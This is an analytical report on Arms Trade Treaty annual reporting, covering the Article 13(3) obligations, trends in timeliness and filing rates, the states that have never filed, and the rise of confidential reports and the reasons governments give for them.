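# Arms Trade Treaty annual reports and the growth of confidential reporting

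## What must states report under the Arms Trade Treaty, and who may read it?

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) governs international trade in conventional arms, meaning weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Its members must control their arms exports, refuse some sales outright (for instance, when they know the weapons would be used for genocide), and report every year on what they exported and imported. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April 2013, by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions, and it entered into force on 24 December 2014, after 50 states had ratified it. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), who work on the treaty at the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, describe it in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* as the first global, legally binding instrument on this trade.

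The annual report covers the weapons listed in Article 2(1): battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Ammunition and parts come under separate articles, which require export controls but no annual report, so a country that exports only artillery shells does not have to report them.

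A state that has joined the treaty is a *State Party*. Solmirano (2026), in *Status of Participation*, counted 118 of them in late August 2026, about 60% of the world's states. Members include 40 of Europe's 43 states but only 11 of Asia's 48. China, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and South Korea are members. The United States, the largest arms exporter, is not. It signed in 2013 but told the UN in 2019 that it would not join, and the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* page still lists it as a signatory that "no longer intends to become a party". Russia, India and Saudi Arabia never signed. Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates signed but have not ratified.

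Supporters of the treaty like to cite the share of major arms traders that have joined or signed it. Wilton Park's *Universalisation* (2026), from a British government centre for policy conferences, puts that share at 86% of the top 50 exporters and 80% of the top 50 importers. These figures include signatories, but only parties have to report. In the treaty's reports, American, Russian and Israeli exports appear, if at all, in the import figures of the parties that bought the weapons.

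### The path of a report

Each State Party must file an *annual report* by 31 May on its arms exports and imports in the previous calendar year. Reports are usually named after the year they cover, so the "2025 reports" are the ones states filed in 2026. A country that traded no arms must still report, but it can file a "nil" report. Because new members get some time to prepare, 118 members owed only 115 reports on 2025. Colombia, for example, had joined by autumn 2025, but its first report covers 2026 and is due in May 2027.

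A government office, often the one that licenses arms exports, compiles the annual report. It can work from licence files, which record what the government permitted, or from customs and delivery records, which show what crossed the border. Each state may choose its report's format, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Reporting Requirements* page. The Conference of States Parties, the yearly meeting of the treaty's members, endorsed a standard form in 2016 and a revised one in 2021, which most governments use. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, counted 70 reports on 2025 by late August. Of these, 55 used the 2021 form, 4 used the 2016 form, 6 came through an online tool, 3 used the form for the UN's own arms register, and 2 used another format.

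The form is mostly a table, with a row for each type of weapon and columns for the number or value of the items and for the partner country. It also has a few boxes about disclosure. In one, the government indicates whether the report "may be made publicly available" (before 2021, the box marked a report as available *only* to States Parties). In another, it declares that it has left information out. A third allows the UN's disarmament office to reuse the figures for the UN register.

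The government sends all this to the Secretariat, the treaty's small permanent office in Geneva, by email or through the website. The Secretariat sends reminders beforehand and allows a seven-day grace period that is not in the treaty, so the working deadline is 7 June. States can still report after that date. Between October 2024 and October 2025, Guatemala filed six overdue reports, the oldest covering 2017.

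In its yearly account of its work, the ATT Secretariat (2026) cites its mandate under Article 18(3) to "receive, make available and distribute" the reports. That mandate does not include checking them. If the government ticked yes to publication, the report goes on the open part of the website, where anyone can read it. If it ticked no, the report goes into a members-only area, where only the Secretariat and the other States Parties can read it. This is a *confidential report*, which some sources call "private" or "restricted". Outsiders can still learn that the state has filed.

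States must also submit an *initial report*, a one-off description of their laws, control lists and procedures, within a year of joining. Nijs counted that 94 of the 116 reports due had been submitted, 23 of them confidentially. This confidentiality probably keeps little from the public, since the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) found that at least 83% of the states with confidential initial reports had described their arms controls publicly in reports under a UN programme on small arms.

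### Article 13(3), clause by clause

The whole annual duty rests on four sentences of the treaty, and none of them is as firm as it looks.

The opening sentence says that each State Party "shall submit annually" a report on its "authorized or actual exports and imports". An authorised transfer is one that a government has licensed, and an actual transfer is one that has taken place. The two figures can differ widely. For example, a government might license the sale of 100 armoured vehicles in 2024, and the manufacturer might deliver 40 in 2025 and 30 in 2026 before the buyer cancels the rest. An exporter that reports authorisations enters 100 vehicles for 2024 and none afterwards. An exporter that reports deliveries enters none for 2024, 40 for 2025 and 30 for 2026, as does a buyer that counts arrivals. All these reports are correct, but the exporter's licences and the buyer's arrivals don't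 match in any year.

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports, imports, transit, trans-shipment (moving cargo from one carrier to another on the way) and brokering, but states need only include exports and imports in their annual reports. The treaty requires a report "concerning" exports and imports, but does not require states to give quantities, models or partner countries. The Stimson Center's *Taking Stock of the Use and Impact of the Revised ATT Reporting* (2024) notes that the treaty neither gives clear guidance on how to report nor obliges anyone to use a standard form, so the columns on the form are only a recommendation.

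The third sentence comes closest to setting a standard of detail. It allows a report to contain "the same information" that the state sends to UN bodies, including the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary public register that dates from 1991. The aim is to spare officials from compiling the same figures twice, and a state that already reports to the register can copy its entry and add nothing more. Oddly, this means a government may publish its figures in the UN register and mark the identical figures confidential in its treaty report.

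Under Article 13(3), reports "may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information." The treaty defines neither term and sets no test for what counts as sensitive, so in effect each government decides what to leave out. Governments do not have to explain an omission or even disclose one. The reporting form has a box for disclosing omissions, which was labelled "voluntary" until the Conference dropped the word in 2021. Ticking the box is still not compulsory, because the form itself is optional.

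The second sentence reads, "Reports shall be made available, and distributed to States Parties by the Secretariat." Readers of the treaty can disagree in good faith about whom the reports must be made available to.

On one reading, the sentence means that the Secretariat makes the reports available to anyone and also distributes them to States Parties. The comma supports this reading. So does the wording, because "made available" would be redundant if only States Parties were meant to see the reports. Article 1 also lists transparency among the treaty's purposes, and lawyers interpret a treaty's words in light of its purpose. The exemption for sensitive information offers weaker support, because removing secrets from a report matters most when outsiders will read it.

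On the other reading, "to States Parties" applies to both verbs, and the public has no right to see the reports. The best evidence for this is that Article 5(4) encourages states to make their national lists of controlled weapons "publicly available", so the drafters could have mentioned the public in Article 13 if they had meant to include it. But Article 5(4) also has the Secretariat make those lists available "to other States Parties", which weakens the argument because it shows that the drafters could have specified the narrower audience too. The exemption for sensitive information does not settle much either, since a government may want to hide a sale from a rival that is itself a member of the treaty.

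The wider reading seems slightly stronger on the wording alone, and legal commentary does not readily settle the question. *Article 13* (2021), a chapter in a book-length commentary on the treaty, introduces the duty by repeating the treaty's wording, including the comma, without specifying who besides the States Parties may read the reports.

In practice, the members settled whether a state may keep its report confidential when they designed the reporting form. The 2016 template, which the Conference endorsed, includes a box for restricting a report to States Parties, and that box makes sense only if each state may choose. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice that shows the parties agree on a treaty's meaning counts towards its interpretation. Whether a recommended form amounts to such an agreement is open to argument, but those who track reporting accept confidential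 reports. Nijs, for the Secretariat, and Stohl and Bramlett, from outside it, both count a confidential report as submitted, with no mark against the state that filed it.

### Four ways for information to go missing

A reader may fail to find a particular arms deal in these reports for any of four reasons. The table shows, for each, who can still see the information and how the treaty is involved.

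| What happens | Who can see the information | Footing in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The state files no report, or files late | Nobody outside the government until the report arrives | Breach of the duty to report by 31 May |
| The state files a confidential report | The Secretariat and the other States Parties | Unclear wording; practice allows it |
| The state withholds sensitive details | The reporting government alone | Article 13(3) expressly allows it |
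| The state aggregates its data | Everyone with access sees totals; only the government sees single deals | No rule on the level of detail |

*Aggregated data* are figures that combine types of weapon or partner countries. An entry such as "small arms, 5,000 items, 12 countries" can be accurate and even complete, but readers cannot tell from it which country received which weapons.

Only the top row describes a breach of the treaty. A government can meet its obligations fully and on time every year while the public learns almost nothing, so a high rate of filing is poor evidence of openness. A confidential report may still be very detailed, and other members may find it more useful than a thin public one. Outsiders cannot check this because they can read only the public reports. Stohl and Bramlett likewise limit their analysis of content to public reports.

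These situations can overlap or change over time. A government might file late, tick the box for confidentiality, and leave out its missile sales. A report missing from one count may appear in the next, as Guatemala's did, so any count of reports received needs a date. If a state switches from public to confidential filing, the number of reports stays the same but fewer of them are public.

Article 13(3) only partly answers questions that also face people who design registers of other sensitive goods. One proposal is for a registry of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon and are essential for making advanced computer chips. Like combat aircraft, these machines are valuable, commercially sensitive and of interest to security services. Whoever drafts the registry's rules will have to decide how much detail each entry must hold, what an owner may leave out, and whether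 the public or only a secretariat may read it. The Arms Trade Treaty provides more than ten years of evidence on what governments do when the rules leave those choices to them.

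## Are fewer reports arriving, and are they arriving later?

More reports arrive now than in the treaty's first years, and governments are about as late with them as they always were. They filed 53 of the 61 required reports covering 2015 and have filed 81 of the 112 covering 2023, so the number of reports has grown but the share of states that file has fallen. Accounts of the treaty tend to combine these facts and describe a steady decline, partly because people use "reporting rate" for three different percentages.

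The *on-time rate* is the share of reports due that governments filed by the deadline, counting the seven days of grace. The *rate at the first conference* is the share they had filed by the next Conference of States Parties, which usually meets in late August, about three months after the deadline. The *rate to date* is the share they have filed by the day of counting, however late. A confidential report counts as filed in all three. Nijs, a policy officer at the Secretariat, presented these figures to the conference in August 2026:

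| Reporting year | Reports due | Filed on time | Filed by the first conference | Filed by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 49% | 72% | 87% (53 reports) |
| 2016 | 75 | 41% | 63% | 79% (59) |
| 2017 | 89 | 42% | 54% | 75% (67) |
| 2018 | 92 | 50% | 60% | 78% (72) |
| 2019 | 97 | 38% | no figure | 77% (75) |
| 2020 | 105 | 44% | 54% | 75% (79) |
| 2021 | 110 | 44% | 57% | 73% (80) |
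| 2022 | 110 | 35% | 58% | 73% (80) |
| 2023 | 112 | 46% | 57% | 72% (81) |
| 2024 | 113 | 44% | 64% | 69% (78) |
| 2025 | 115 | 41% | 61% | 61% (70) |

The last two columns agree for 2025 because the August 2026 conference was the first after that deadline. The gap for 2019 coincides with the year the conference took place in writing. Stohl and Bramlett give the Stimson Center's count for that autumn as 54% of the 2019 reports, similar to the years on either side.

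### Punctuality

The on-time rate has been low from the start but has not fallen steadily. It was 49% for 2015, 50% for 2018, 35% for 2022 and 46% for 2023. It averaged 44% over the first five reporting years and 42% over the last five. A straight line fitted to all eleven years falls by about a third of a percentage point a year, but it is close to flat without 2015. A few governments can also change the rate from one year to the next. The drop from 44% for 2024 to 41% for 2025 reflects three fewer governments filing on time, 47 in 2026 compared with 50 in 2025.

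Fewer reports arriving on time does not necessarily mean fewer arriving overall. Only 35% of the reports due for 2022 met the deadline, the lowest share so far, but 58% had arrived by the August conference. For 2023, 46% of governments met the deadline and 57% had reported by the August conference.

A shortage of staff alone does not explain why governments report late. Stohl and Bramlett found that 50 governments had filed their reports on 2024 by 7 June 2025. Another 22 filed over the next four months, including Germany, the United Kingdom, Denmark and South Korea, all of which have long-established export licensing offices. France had still not filed by 5 October. Nine of the 50 governments that filed on time were from countries that the UN classes as least developed or as small island developing states, including Benin, Sierra Leone and Palau.

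The Secretariat changed how it calculates the on-time rate in its slides between March and August 2026, so the earlier and later figures can't be compared directly. Nijs put the rate for the 2024 reports at 69% in August 2025 and 65% in March 2026, but by August 2026 the figure was 44%. The same 50 reports had arrived on time in each case. The earlier slides divided those 50 by the number of reports filed so far (72, then 77), and the latest slides divided them by the number due (113). Under the old method, every late report lowered the on-time rate, while a state that never filed did not affect it. Comparing the old 69% for 2024 with the new 41% for 2025 would therefore suggest a collapse that did not happen.

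### Why recent years look worse than they will

The rate to date falls from 87% for 2015 to 69% for 2024, rising only once, for 2018. The Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (2025) is presumably referring to this decline when it says that annual reporting rates have "steadily decreased" since reporting began. But the column compares reports that governments have had ten years to file with reports they have had three months to file. Late reports keep coming in, so the newest years always have the lowest rates.

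The Secretariat uses the 2021 reports as its example. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), prepared for the August 2026 conference, gives their reporting rate as 62% when the working group first discussed them ahead of the 2023 conference, and 72% in March 2026. The rate was 44% at the deadline in June 2022, 57% at the conference that August, 71% in August 2025 and 73% in August 2026, so it was still rising more than four years after the deadline.

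So the fair comparison is between years at the same age. The Secretariat's slides allow it for the 2023 and 2024 reports:

| Time since the deadline | 2023 reports | 2024 reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | 57% (64 of 112) | 64% (72 of 113) |
| Between 9 and 10 months | 63% (71 of 112) | 68% (77 of 113) |
| About 15 months | 69% (77 of 112) | 69% (78 of 113) |

In the August 2026 figures, the reporting rate for 2024 is three points below the rate for 2023, but the 2023 reports have had a year longer to arrive. Measured the same number of months after the deadline, the 2024 rate was higher than the 2023 rate for the first ten months and level with it at fifteen. The rate for 2025 was 61% after three months, which is lower than for 2024 but higher than for every year from 2017 to 2023 for which the Secretariat has a figure.

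Alexandra Marksteiner of the ATT Monitor, a civil-society project that grades the reports, gave a similar warning at a press launch in August 2026, transcribed in *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (United Nations, 2026). Marksteiner said that the project had more reports at its yearly cut-off date than a year earlier, and that 2024 looked like the lowest year only because governments had meanwhile filed many overdue reports for earlier years.

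These overdue reports tend to arrive in batches. Stohl and Bramlett's lists show that 15 countries filed 28 of them between October 2024 and October 2025. Another 11 arrived between March and August 2026, all from three small island countries: five from Seychelles, four from the Bahamas and two from Samoa. When a ministry clears its backlog, the reporting rates for several past years rise together, so the older part of the record looks a little better with each new count.

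Time explains only part of the decline, however. No more reports for 2015 or 2016 arrived between August 2025 and August 2026, and only one each arrived for 2017 and 2018. Yet the reporting rate is 87% for 2015 and between 75% and 79% for the next four years. Late reports are unlikely to close that gap, so something else must have changed after the first round.

The Secretariat, the Stimson Center and the ATT Monitor also publish slightly different figures for the same year, for dull reasons. Most of the differences come down to the date of counting:

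- For the 2024 reports, Stohl and Bramlett have 64% (October 2025), Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), a statement on the ATT Monitor's behalf, has 68% at the project's cut-off date, and the Secretariat has 69% (August 2026).
- For the on-time rate of the 2023 reports, the Stimson Center has 44% and the Secretariat 46%. The Stimson Center normally counts what is on the Secretariat's website on 7 June, and a report that arrived on time may not be there yet.
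- For the on-time rate of the 2025 reports, the ATT Monitor has 40% and the Secretariat 41%. With 115 reports due, that is a difference of one report.

Counts for the first round differ more. In *After the First Annual Reports to the Arms Trade Treaty*, Bales and Mutschler (2016) found that 34 of the 64 reports due, or 53%, had arrived on time, and that 47 had arrived by the end of September. The Secretariat's 49% corresponds to 30 out of 61. The Secretariat excludes five states, including Switzerland, Liberia and Moldova, that reported on 2015 before they were required to. Bales and Mutschler discuss those three countries' reports, so their total probably includes at least some of the five.

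### Old members and new

As membership grew after the first round, the number of states that owed a report rose from 61 for 2015 to 113 for 2024. The 52 additional states have behaved quite differently from the original group.

In March 2026 the Secretariat had 77 of the 113 reports due on 2024, or 68%. The working group's report gives a rate of 83% for the 61 states that already had to report on 2015. That is 50 or 51 states, though neither matches the published figure exactly (50 would be 82% and 51 would be 83.6%). The remaining 26 or 27 reports came from the 52 newer members, a rate of 50% or 52%.

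The same numbers show where the fall from 87% came from:

- If all 113 states had reported on 2024 at the 2015 rate of 53 in 61, the Secretariat would have had 98 reports. It had 77, a shortfall of 21.
- The original members filed 51 reports, against 53 for 2015. They account for 2 of the 21.
- The newer members would have filed 45 reports at the 2015 rate and filed 26. They account for the other 19.

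So about nine-tenths of the fall, or 17 of the 19 percentage points, comes from the newer members. The rest may not be a real decline. The original members' 87% includes reports filed late over ten years, whereas their 83% for 2024 was counted less than ten months after the deadline, and some of the missing reports will still arrive. Stohl and Bramlett tracked individual states and also found that most were still reporting. By October 2025, 49 of the 53 governments that had filed a report on 2015 had also filed one on 2023.

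The figures suggest that a fairly stable group of states keeps reporting while many that joined the treaty later never started, rather than that the same states are gradually losing interest. The number of reports rose from 53 for 2015 to 79 for 2020 and has stayed around 80 since, although the number due kept rising slowly.

Being new to the treaty is probably only part of the explanation, though, since many of these states joined in 2015 or 2016 and have had most of a decade to learn the form. The Secretariat says many later members joined without an established national control system, meaning the laws, licensing office and records a government needs to compile a report. This explanation fits the list of states that have never filed.

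### The states that never file

By 5 October 2025, 23 of the 113 states that owed at least one annual report had never filed any. Stohl and Bramlett name them and give the number of reports each one owed:

| Region | States that had never filed | Average reports overdue |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 12: Guinea, Chad, Mauritania, Cabo Verde, Central African Republic, Ghana, Togo, Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique, Namibia, São Tomé and Príncipe, Gabon | 6.7 |
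| Americas | 6: Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Belize, Dominica | 9.7 |
| Asia | 2: Lebanon, Afghanistan | 4.5 |
| Europe | 2: San Marino, Andorra | 5 |
| Oceania | 1: Niue | 4 |

Seventeen of the 23 (74%) are least developed countries, small island developing states, or both. Only five of the 23 belong to the original 61 (Guinea and four Caribbean islands). The other 18 make up more than a third of the 52 newer members, and that alone explains much of why only half of that group reports.

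A small group of countries accounts for most of the missing reports. For the reporting years 2015 to 2024, states owed 964 reports and had filed 705 by October 2025, leaving 259 missing. The 23 states that had never filed owed 161 of those, or 62%. Without these states, the reporting rate for 2024 on that date rises from 64% to 80%.

The reporting rate also counts every state equally, however much it buys or sells. A missing report from Niue lowers the rate as much as one from France, but France is one of the world's largest arms exporters, and its report covers many deliveries that importers outside the treaty will never report. None of the 23 is a large exporter. A few late or missing reports from large exporters could make the arms trade harder to follow than two dozen missing reports from countries that import some rifles for the police.

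In October 2025, another 23 states had filed some but not all of their required reports. They owed the remaining 98 missing reports. Six of them (Austria, Estonia, France, Hungary, Kazakhstan and Moldova) lacked only the report on 2024.

That left 67 states, or 59%, in full compliance, meaning they had filed every report they owed. The share had risen to 63% by March 2026. Late reports count under this measure, so Guatemala is among the 67 because it filed a batch of overdue reports. The ATT Monitor is stricter and counts a state as fully compliant only if its report was both on time and public. By that test, only a third of states complied for 2024. Anyone who quotes a "compliance rate" for the treaty should say which measure they are using.

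The list of 23 is slowly getting shorter. The Philippines, the Bahamas and Guyana filed their first reports in 2025. The Bahamas and Guyana had owed theirs since 2016. Andorra joined the list in 2025 by missing its first deadline. Control Arms told the August conference that the Central African Republic and Togo had filed for the first time in 2026, on their 2025 transfers. Both still owe the eight older reports, since all the overdue reports the Secretariat received between March and August came from the three island countries.

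### Why they don't file

The Stimson Center has asked non-reporting governments for their reasons. It sorts the obstacles into four kinds (not knowing the obligation, lack of staff and money, trouble between ministries, and political or security worries) and attributes many of them to a lack of resources and capacity. Wilton Park also lists administrative burden and governments' fears for their national security. Paraguay gave an example of the practical difficulties at the working group's March 2026 meeting. It has digital systems for tracing arms from import to end user, but said it still has trouble combining information from different institutions and reconciling it with customs data.

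A lack of capacity does not explain every missing report. Madagascar, Palau and Sierra Leone have few officials to spare, but all met the June 2025 deadline with a nil report. Many of the states that have never filed probably trade little, so in some years a nil report would be enough for them too. San Marino is rich, yet it owed nine reports. When states like these do not report, the likelier reason is that no particular official has the job, or that nobody minds when the report is missing.

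Other members have little to threaten non-reporting states with. After the first round of reporting, Bales and Mutschler proposed helping governments that want to report but cannot, and imposing consequences on those that decline the help, up to other members refusing to license arms exports to them. They acknowledged that unless exporters treated non-members similarly, states would be penalized for having joined, and others would have a reason to stay out.

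The members have followed the first track. They finance a trust fund that has paid for 119 projects to put the treaty into practice. The Secretariat offers training, reminders and an online reporting tool, though governments used the tool for only 8% of the reports on 2024, down from 18% for 2018. Delegates to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting were asked in March 2026 for new ideas to promote reporting, and offered none. Five months later, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), the conference repeated its expectation that all members "submit any outstanding reports without exception", but named no consequence for those that do not.

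## How many states keep their reports confidential, and why?

About three in ten annual reports are now confidential. For 2015 it was fewer than one in ten. The share rose by three to seven percentage points every year until it reached 35% for 2020, and since then it has been level or slightly lower. Nijs gave the series to the August 2026 conference in percentages. Multiplying them by the number of reports filed gives the counts in the last two columns:

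| Reporting year | Reports filed | Share confidential | Confidential reports | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 53 | 8% | 4 | 49 |
| 2016 | 59 | 12% | 7 | 52 |
| 2017 | 67 | 15% | 10 | 57 |
| 2018 | 72 | 22% | 16 | 56 |
| 2019 | 75 | 29% | 22 | 53 |
| 2020 | 79 | 35% | 28 | 51 |
| 2021 | 80 | 34% | 27 | 53 |
| 2022 | 80 | 33% | 26 | 54 |
| 2023 | 81 | 30% | 24 | 57 |
| 2024 | 78 | 31% | 24 | 54 |
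| 2025 | 70 | 30% | 21 | 49 |

The number of public reports has stayed between 49 and 57 in every reporting year so far, although the number of states that owe a report has nearly doubled. Governments filed 26 more reports on 2020 than on 2015, the first reporting year, but only two more public ones. The rest of the increase was in confidential reports, which are kept in the members-only part of the treaty's website.

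Confidential reporting spread fairly steadily in the first six reporting years, but not in the five since. People who follow the treaty still tend to describe it as spreading. Wilton Park's summary of a January 2026 meeting, for example, described "a consistent trend toward private reporting".

Other counts of the same reports agree closely. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026), a brief from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists four confidential reports for 2015, 26 each for 2020 and 2021, and 24 for 2024. Stohl and Bramlett give the confidential share for 2015 as 7%, while the Secretariat gives 8%. Both figures probably describe the same four reports. Four is 8% of 53 reports, and 7% of the 58 reached by including five that states filed before they were required to.

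### Why the older years keep changing

States can report years late, and a confidential report on 2020 that arrives in 2025 raises the confidential share for 2020. The Stimson Center's *2020 ATT Annual Reports* counted 17 confidential reports on 2020 in autumn 2021. Costa and Holtom counted 26 by February 2026, and the Secretariat's percentage for August 2026 implies 28.

The share of reports that were confidential rose along with the number. Stohl and Bramlett put the reporting rate for 2020 in that first autumn at 56% of the 105 reports due, or 59 reports, so the 17 confidential ones made up 29%. Another 20 reports on 2020 have arrived since, and 11 of them were confidential if no government has changed the status of a report it had already filed.

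Overdue reports are more often confidential than punctual ones. Stohl and Bramlett list the 28 overdue reports that arrived in the year to October 2025, and they also list the governments that have never published a report. At least 15 of the 28 came from governments on the second list, so they were confidential: six from Guatemala, four from Paraguay, two each from Brazil and from Antigua and Barbuda, and one from the Philippines. When one of these governments clears a backlog, the share of confidential reports rises for several past years at once.

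The apparent slight decline in the table since 2020 may not be real, because late reports for the newer years have had less time to arrive. Counted in the first autumn after the deadline, the confidential share was 29% for 2020 and 31% for 2024. For 2025 it was 30% in late August. The shares for 2024 and 2025 will probably rise by a point or two over the next few years, without any government having become more secretive.

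### Who files confidentially

By 5 October 2025, 72 governments had reported on 2024, and 22 of them had done so confidentially. Stohl and Bramlett looked up how each of the 22 had reported before:

| Reporting history | States |
|---|---|
| Has never published a report | Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Brazil, China, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Nigeria, Philippines, Seychelles, State of Palestine |
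| Filed its first report ever, confidentially | Bahamas |
| Used to publish, then switched | Albania, Croatia, Georgia, Latvia, Lithuania, Mauritius, Paraguay, Senegal |
| Usually confidential, with one public report | Cyprus, Maldives |
| Confidential for 2015, public for 2016 to 2023, confidential again for 2024 | Slovakia |

Of the 22 states that kept their reports confidential, China is the only one among the world's biggest arms exporters. Germany, Italy, Spain, South Korea and the United Kingdom all published their reports on 2024. The share of reports that are confidential is therefore a bad guide to the share of the arms trade that is hidden. If China made its reports public, it would reveal more trade than most of the other 21 states combined would by doing the same.

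The same list helps explain the rise in confidential reports. Some governments that had been publishing their reports stopped, while others chose confidentiality from their first report. The new reporters account for somewhat more of the rise.

Four governments reported confidentially on 2015. One was Slovakia, but Stohl and Bramlett do not name the other three, which may have gone public since or may be among the ten that have never published. So of the 22 governments that reported confidentially on 2024, between 18 and 21 had not done so for 2015. These include the eight that used to publish, who account for about two-fifths of the increase. The other 10 to 13 began with a confidential report. Among them are Cyprus and the Maldives, which each later published one report.

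Five of the ten governments that have never published a report (China, Brazil, Guatemala, the Philippines and the State of Palestine) joined the treaty after the first reports fell due in 2016. If the eight governments that switched to confidential reporting had kept publishing, 14 of the 72 reports on 2024 (19%) would have been confidential. If instead the 13 governments other than Slovakia whose first report was confidential had published their reports on 2024, nine (13%) would have been confidential.

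Initial reports show the same trend. Each state files only one, apart from occasional updates, so hardly any of a rise in confidentiality can come from states switching from public to confidential reporting. The Stimson Center's *Taking Stock of ATT Initial Reports* (2022) found that, as of December 2021, none of the first 25 initial reports was confidential, but 16 of the latest 25 were. Later filers' preference for confidentiality seems to have weakened since then, as the number of confidential initial reports has risen by only three, from 20 to 23, while the total has risen by ten.

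Barbados, Brazil and the Philippines have all published their initial reports but have never published an annual report. These governments are willing to disclose their arms control laws to foreigners but not their arms purchases and sales. The pattern is similar but weaker in Europe, where three states have a confidential initial report and 12 have filed at least one confidential annual report.

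Experience with the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that when members of a register can choose whether to publish or restrict their reports, many will make that choice with their first filing and then keep to it. New members' habits therefore matter to anyone designing such a register. Persuading states to publish later is slow, and Costa and Holtom count 16 that have only ever filed confidential reports.

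### Governments that changed their minds

Some states switch between public and confidential reporting. By August 2025, according to the Stimson Center, 42 States Parties had filed a confidential annual report at least once. Only 15 of them had never filed a public one. At least seven had moved from consistently public reports to consistently confidential ones, and at least three had moved the other way. The remaining 17 had gone back and forth with no pattern that the Center could find.

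Greece is among the states that have returned to public reporting. It published its first report, covering 2016, a year before it had to report. It then filed confidential reports for 2017 to 2022. In 2025 it published its 2023 report, which was late, and its 2024 report, which was on time.

Finland published its reports for seven years, then restricted the one on 2022. For 2023 it made its exports public and kept its imports confidential, which Stohl and Bramlett call a "hybrid" report. For 2024 it published everything again. Stohl and Bramlett record no reason, but fear of Russia may explain the restrictions. Finland has a long border with Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Finland was buying weapons quickly. The hybrid report is consistent with this explanation, because a country worried about a neighbour's army has more reason to hide the weapons it is acquiring than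 those it is selling.

Slovakia's switch to confidential reporting is harder to explain. It published eight reports in a row. The last of these, covering 2023, was late and arrived after October 2024. By June 2025, at most eight months later, Slovakia had filed its report covering 2024, on time and confidentially.

Paraguay published its reports on 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2019, then filed nothing more until 2025. That year it filed its report on 2024 on time, together with the four overdue reports for 2020 to 2023, and restricted all five. This was one decision, made in 2025 and possibly by one official, although a table by reporting year would suggest that the government had been secretive since 2020. The Stimson Center has suggested that changes in staff or in national policy may lie behind some confidential reports, and either would produce a batch like Paraguay's.

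With about 80 reports a year, each government that switches changes the confidential share by a little more than one percentage point. For 2024, Greece and Finland switched from confidential to public reports, while Paraguay and Slovakia did the reverse, so their effects on the share cancelled out.

### The reasons governments give

States Parties have "rarely indicated" why they restrict a report, as the Stimson Center puts it, and nothing in the treaty obliges them to. Most of what outsiders know about their reasons comes from a survey that the Stimson Center and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) carried out in 2021. Governments that answered it offered four explanations:

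- they had restricted the report by mistake;
- they were concerned about releasing information they regarded as sensitive;
- they had security concerns;
- they had an obligation under some regional, multilateral or international agreement.

The survey is thin evidence. In *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, Varisco, Maletta and Robin (2021) say they sent it to all 110 states that were then parties, 31 that had signed without ratifying, and 18 important states outside the treaty. Of these 159 states, 35 replied, all but one of them parties. The "vast majority" were European and the rest came from the Americas, Africa and Oceania, so no Asian state, including China, took part. Varisco and colleagues say the results do not represent all parties and miss countries that may be struggling with the treaty. Researchers then interviewed officials from 19 of the 35 states.

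The Stimson Center does not report how many governments gave each of the four explanations, so its list shows possible motives but not how common they are. It also has not published how many of the 35 respondents had ever filed a confidential report. Its factsheets from 2022, March 2024 and 2025 repeat the same list, so the evidence on motives still dates from 2021. That evidence comes from a mostly European sample, though 30 of the 42 states that had restricted a report by August 2025 were not European.

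Some of the four can be checked against what governments did.

*Mistakes* are a plausible cause. The Stimson Center's study of initial reports also concluded that some states seemed to have restricted theirs by accident. *Taking Stock of Arms Trade Treaty Reporting* (Stohl 2022), a presentation to the treaty's working group, listed confusion between public reports, private reports and the right to exclude information among governments' difficulties. An official worried about one missile contract may restrict the whole report without realising that the treaty lets the state omit that contract and publish the rest. Mistakes could explain some of the 17 governments with no pattern, but they can hardly explain the ten governments that have restricted every report they filed.

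*Sensitive information* and *security* overlap, since most of what governments regard as sensitive in an arms report is sensitive for reasons of security or commerce. Either can justify hiding an entry, but it is less clear that they justify hiding a whole report, because Article 13(3) lets states remove the sensitive entries. Some governments may feel that gaps are themselves revealing, because a rival who sees a report that lists everything except missiles knows where to look. A small country that buys from a single supplier may also have nothing left to publish after removing the sensitive entries.

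Security concerns over the war in Ukraine cannot explain the general rise in confidential reporting, which came before the invasion. The confidential share reached 29% for 2019 and was also 29% among the 2020 reports that had arrived by autumn 2021, some months before the invasion. It did not rise for the 2021 reports, which were due three months after the invasion. Finland aside, governments have mostly responded to the war by leaving details out of reports that they still publish.

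*Obligations under other agreements* are the most puzzling explanation, because the Stimson Center does not name the agreements. Some arms control arrangements do rely on confidential exchange. Costa and Holtom give the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that coordinate their controls and share their licence refusals only with each other. But promising to protect other governments' information does not stop a state from publishing its own sales. European Union rules are an even weaker explanation, because they require members to supply licensing information for public EU reports and an online database. Under these same rules, Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia filed confidential reports for 2024, while Germany, Spain and Sweden published theirs.

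Officials at the Wilton Park meeting added political sensitivity, a motive missing from the survey list. A sale can embarrass a government without endangering anyone, for instance when the buyer is unpopular with the seller's voters. A government is unlikely to give this reason in a questionnaire and can easily describe it as a security concern. Costa and Holtom propose that governments explain to the treaty's working group why they withhold information, as Sweden has done for leaving the number of missiles it exports out of its public reports. So far this remains a suggestion.

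### Publishing the same trade elsewhere

Most states that file confidential reports do not consistently keep their arms transfers secret, so the need for secrecy does not seem to fully explain the practice. The Stimson Center found that approximately 95% of the 42 states that had filed a confidential report by August 2025 had also reported publicly on their arms exports and imports at some time, either under the treaty or to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. Nineteen of the 42 had sent the UN register a public report for the same year as a confidential one under the treaty.

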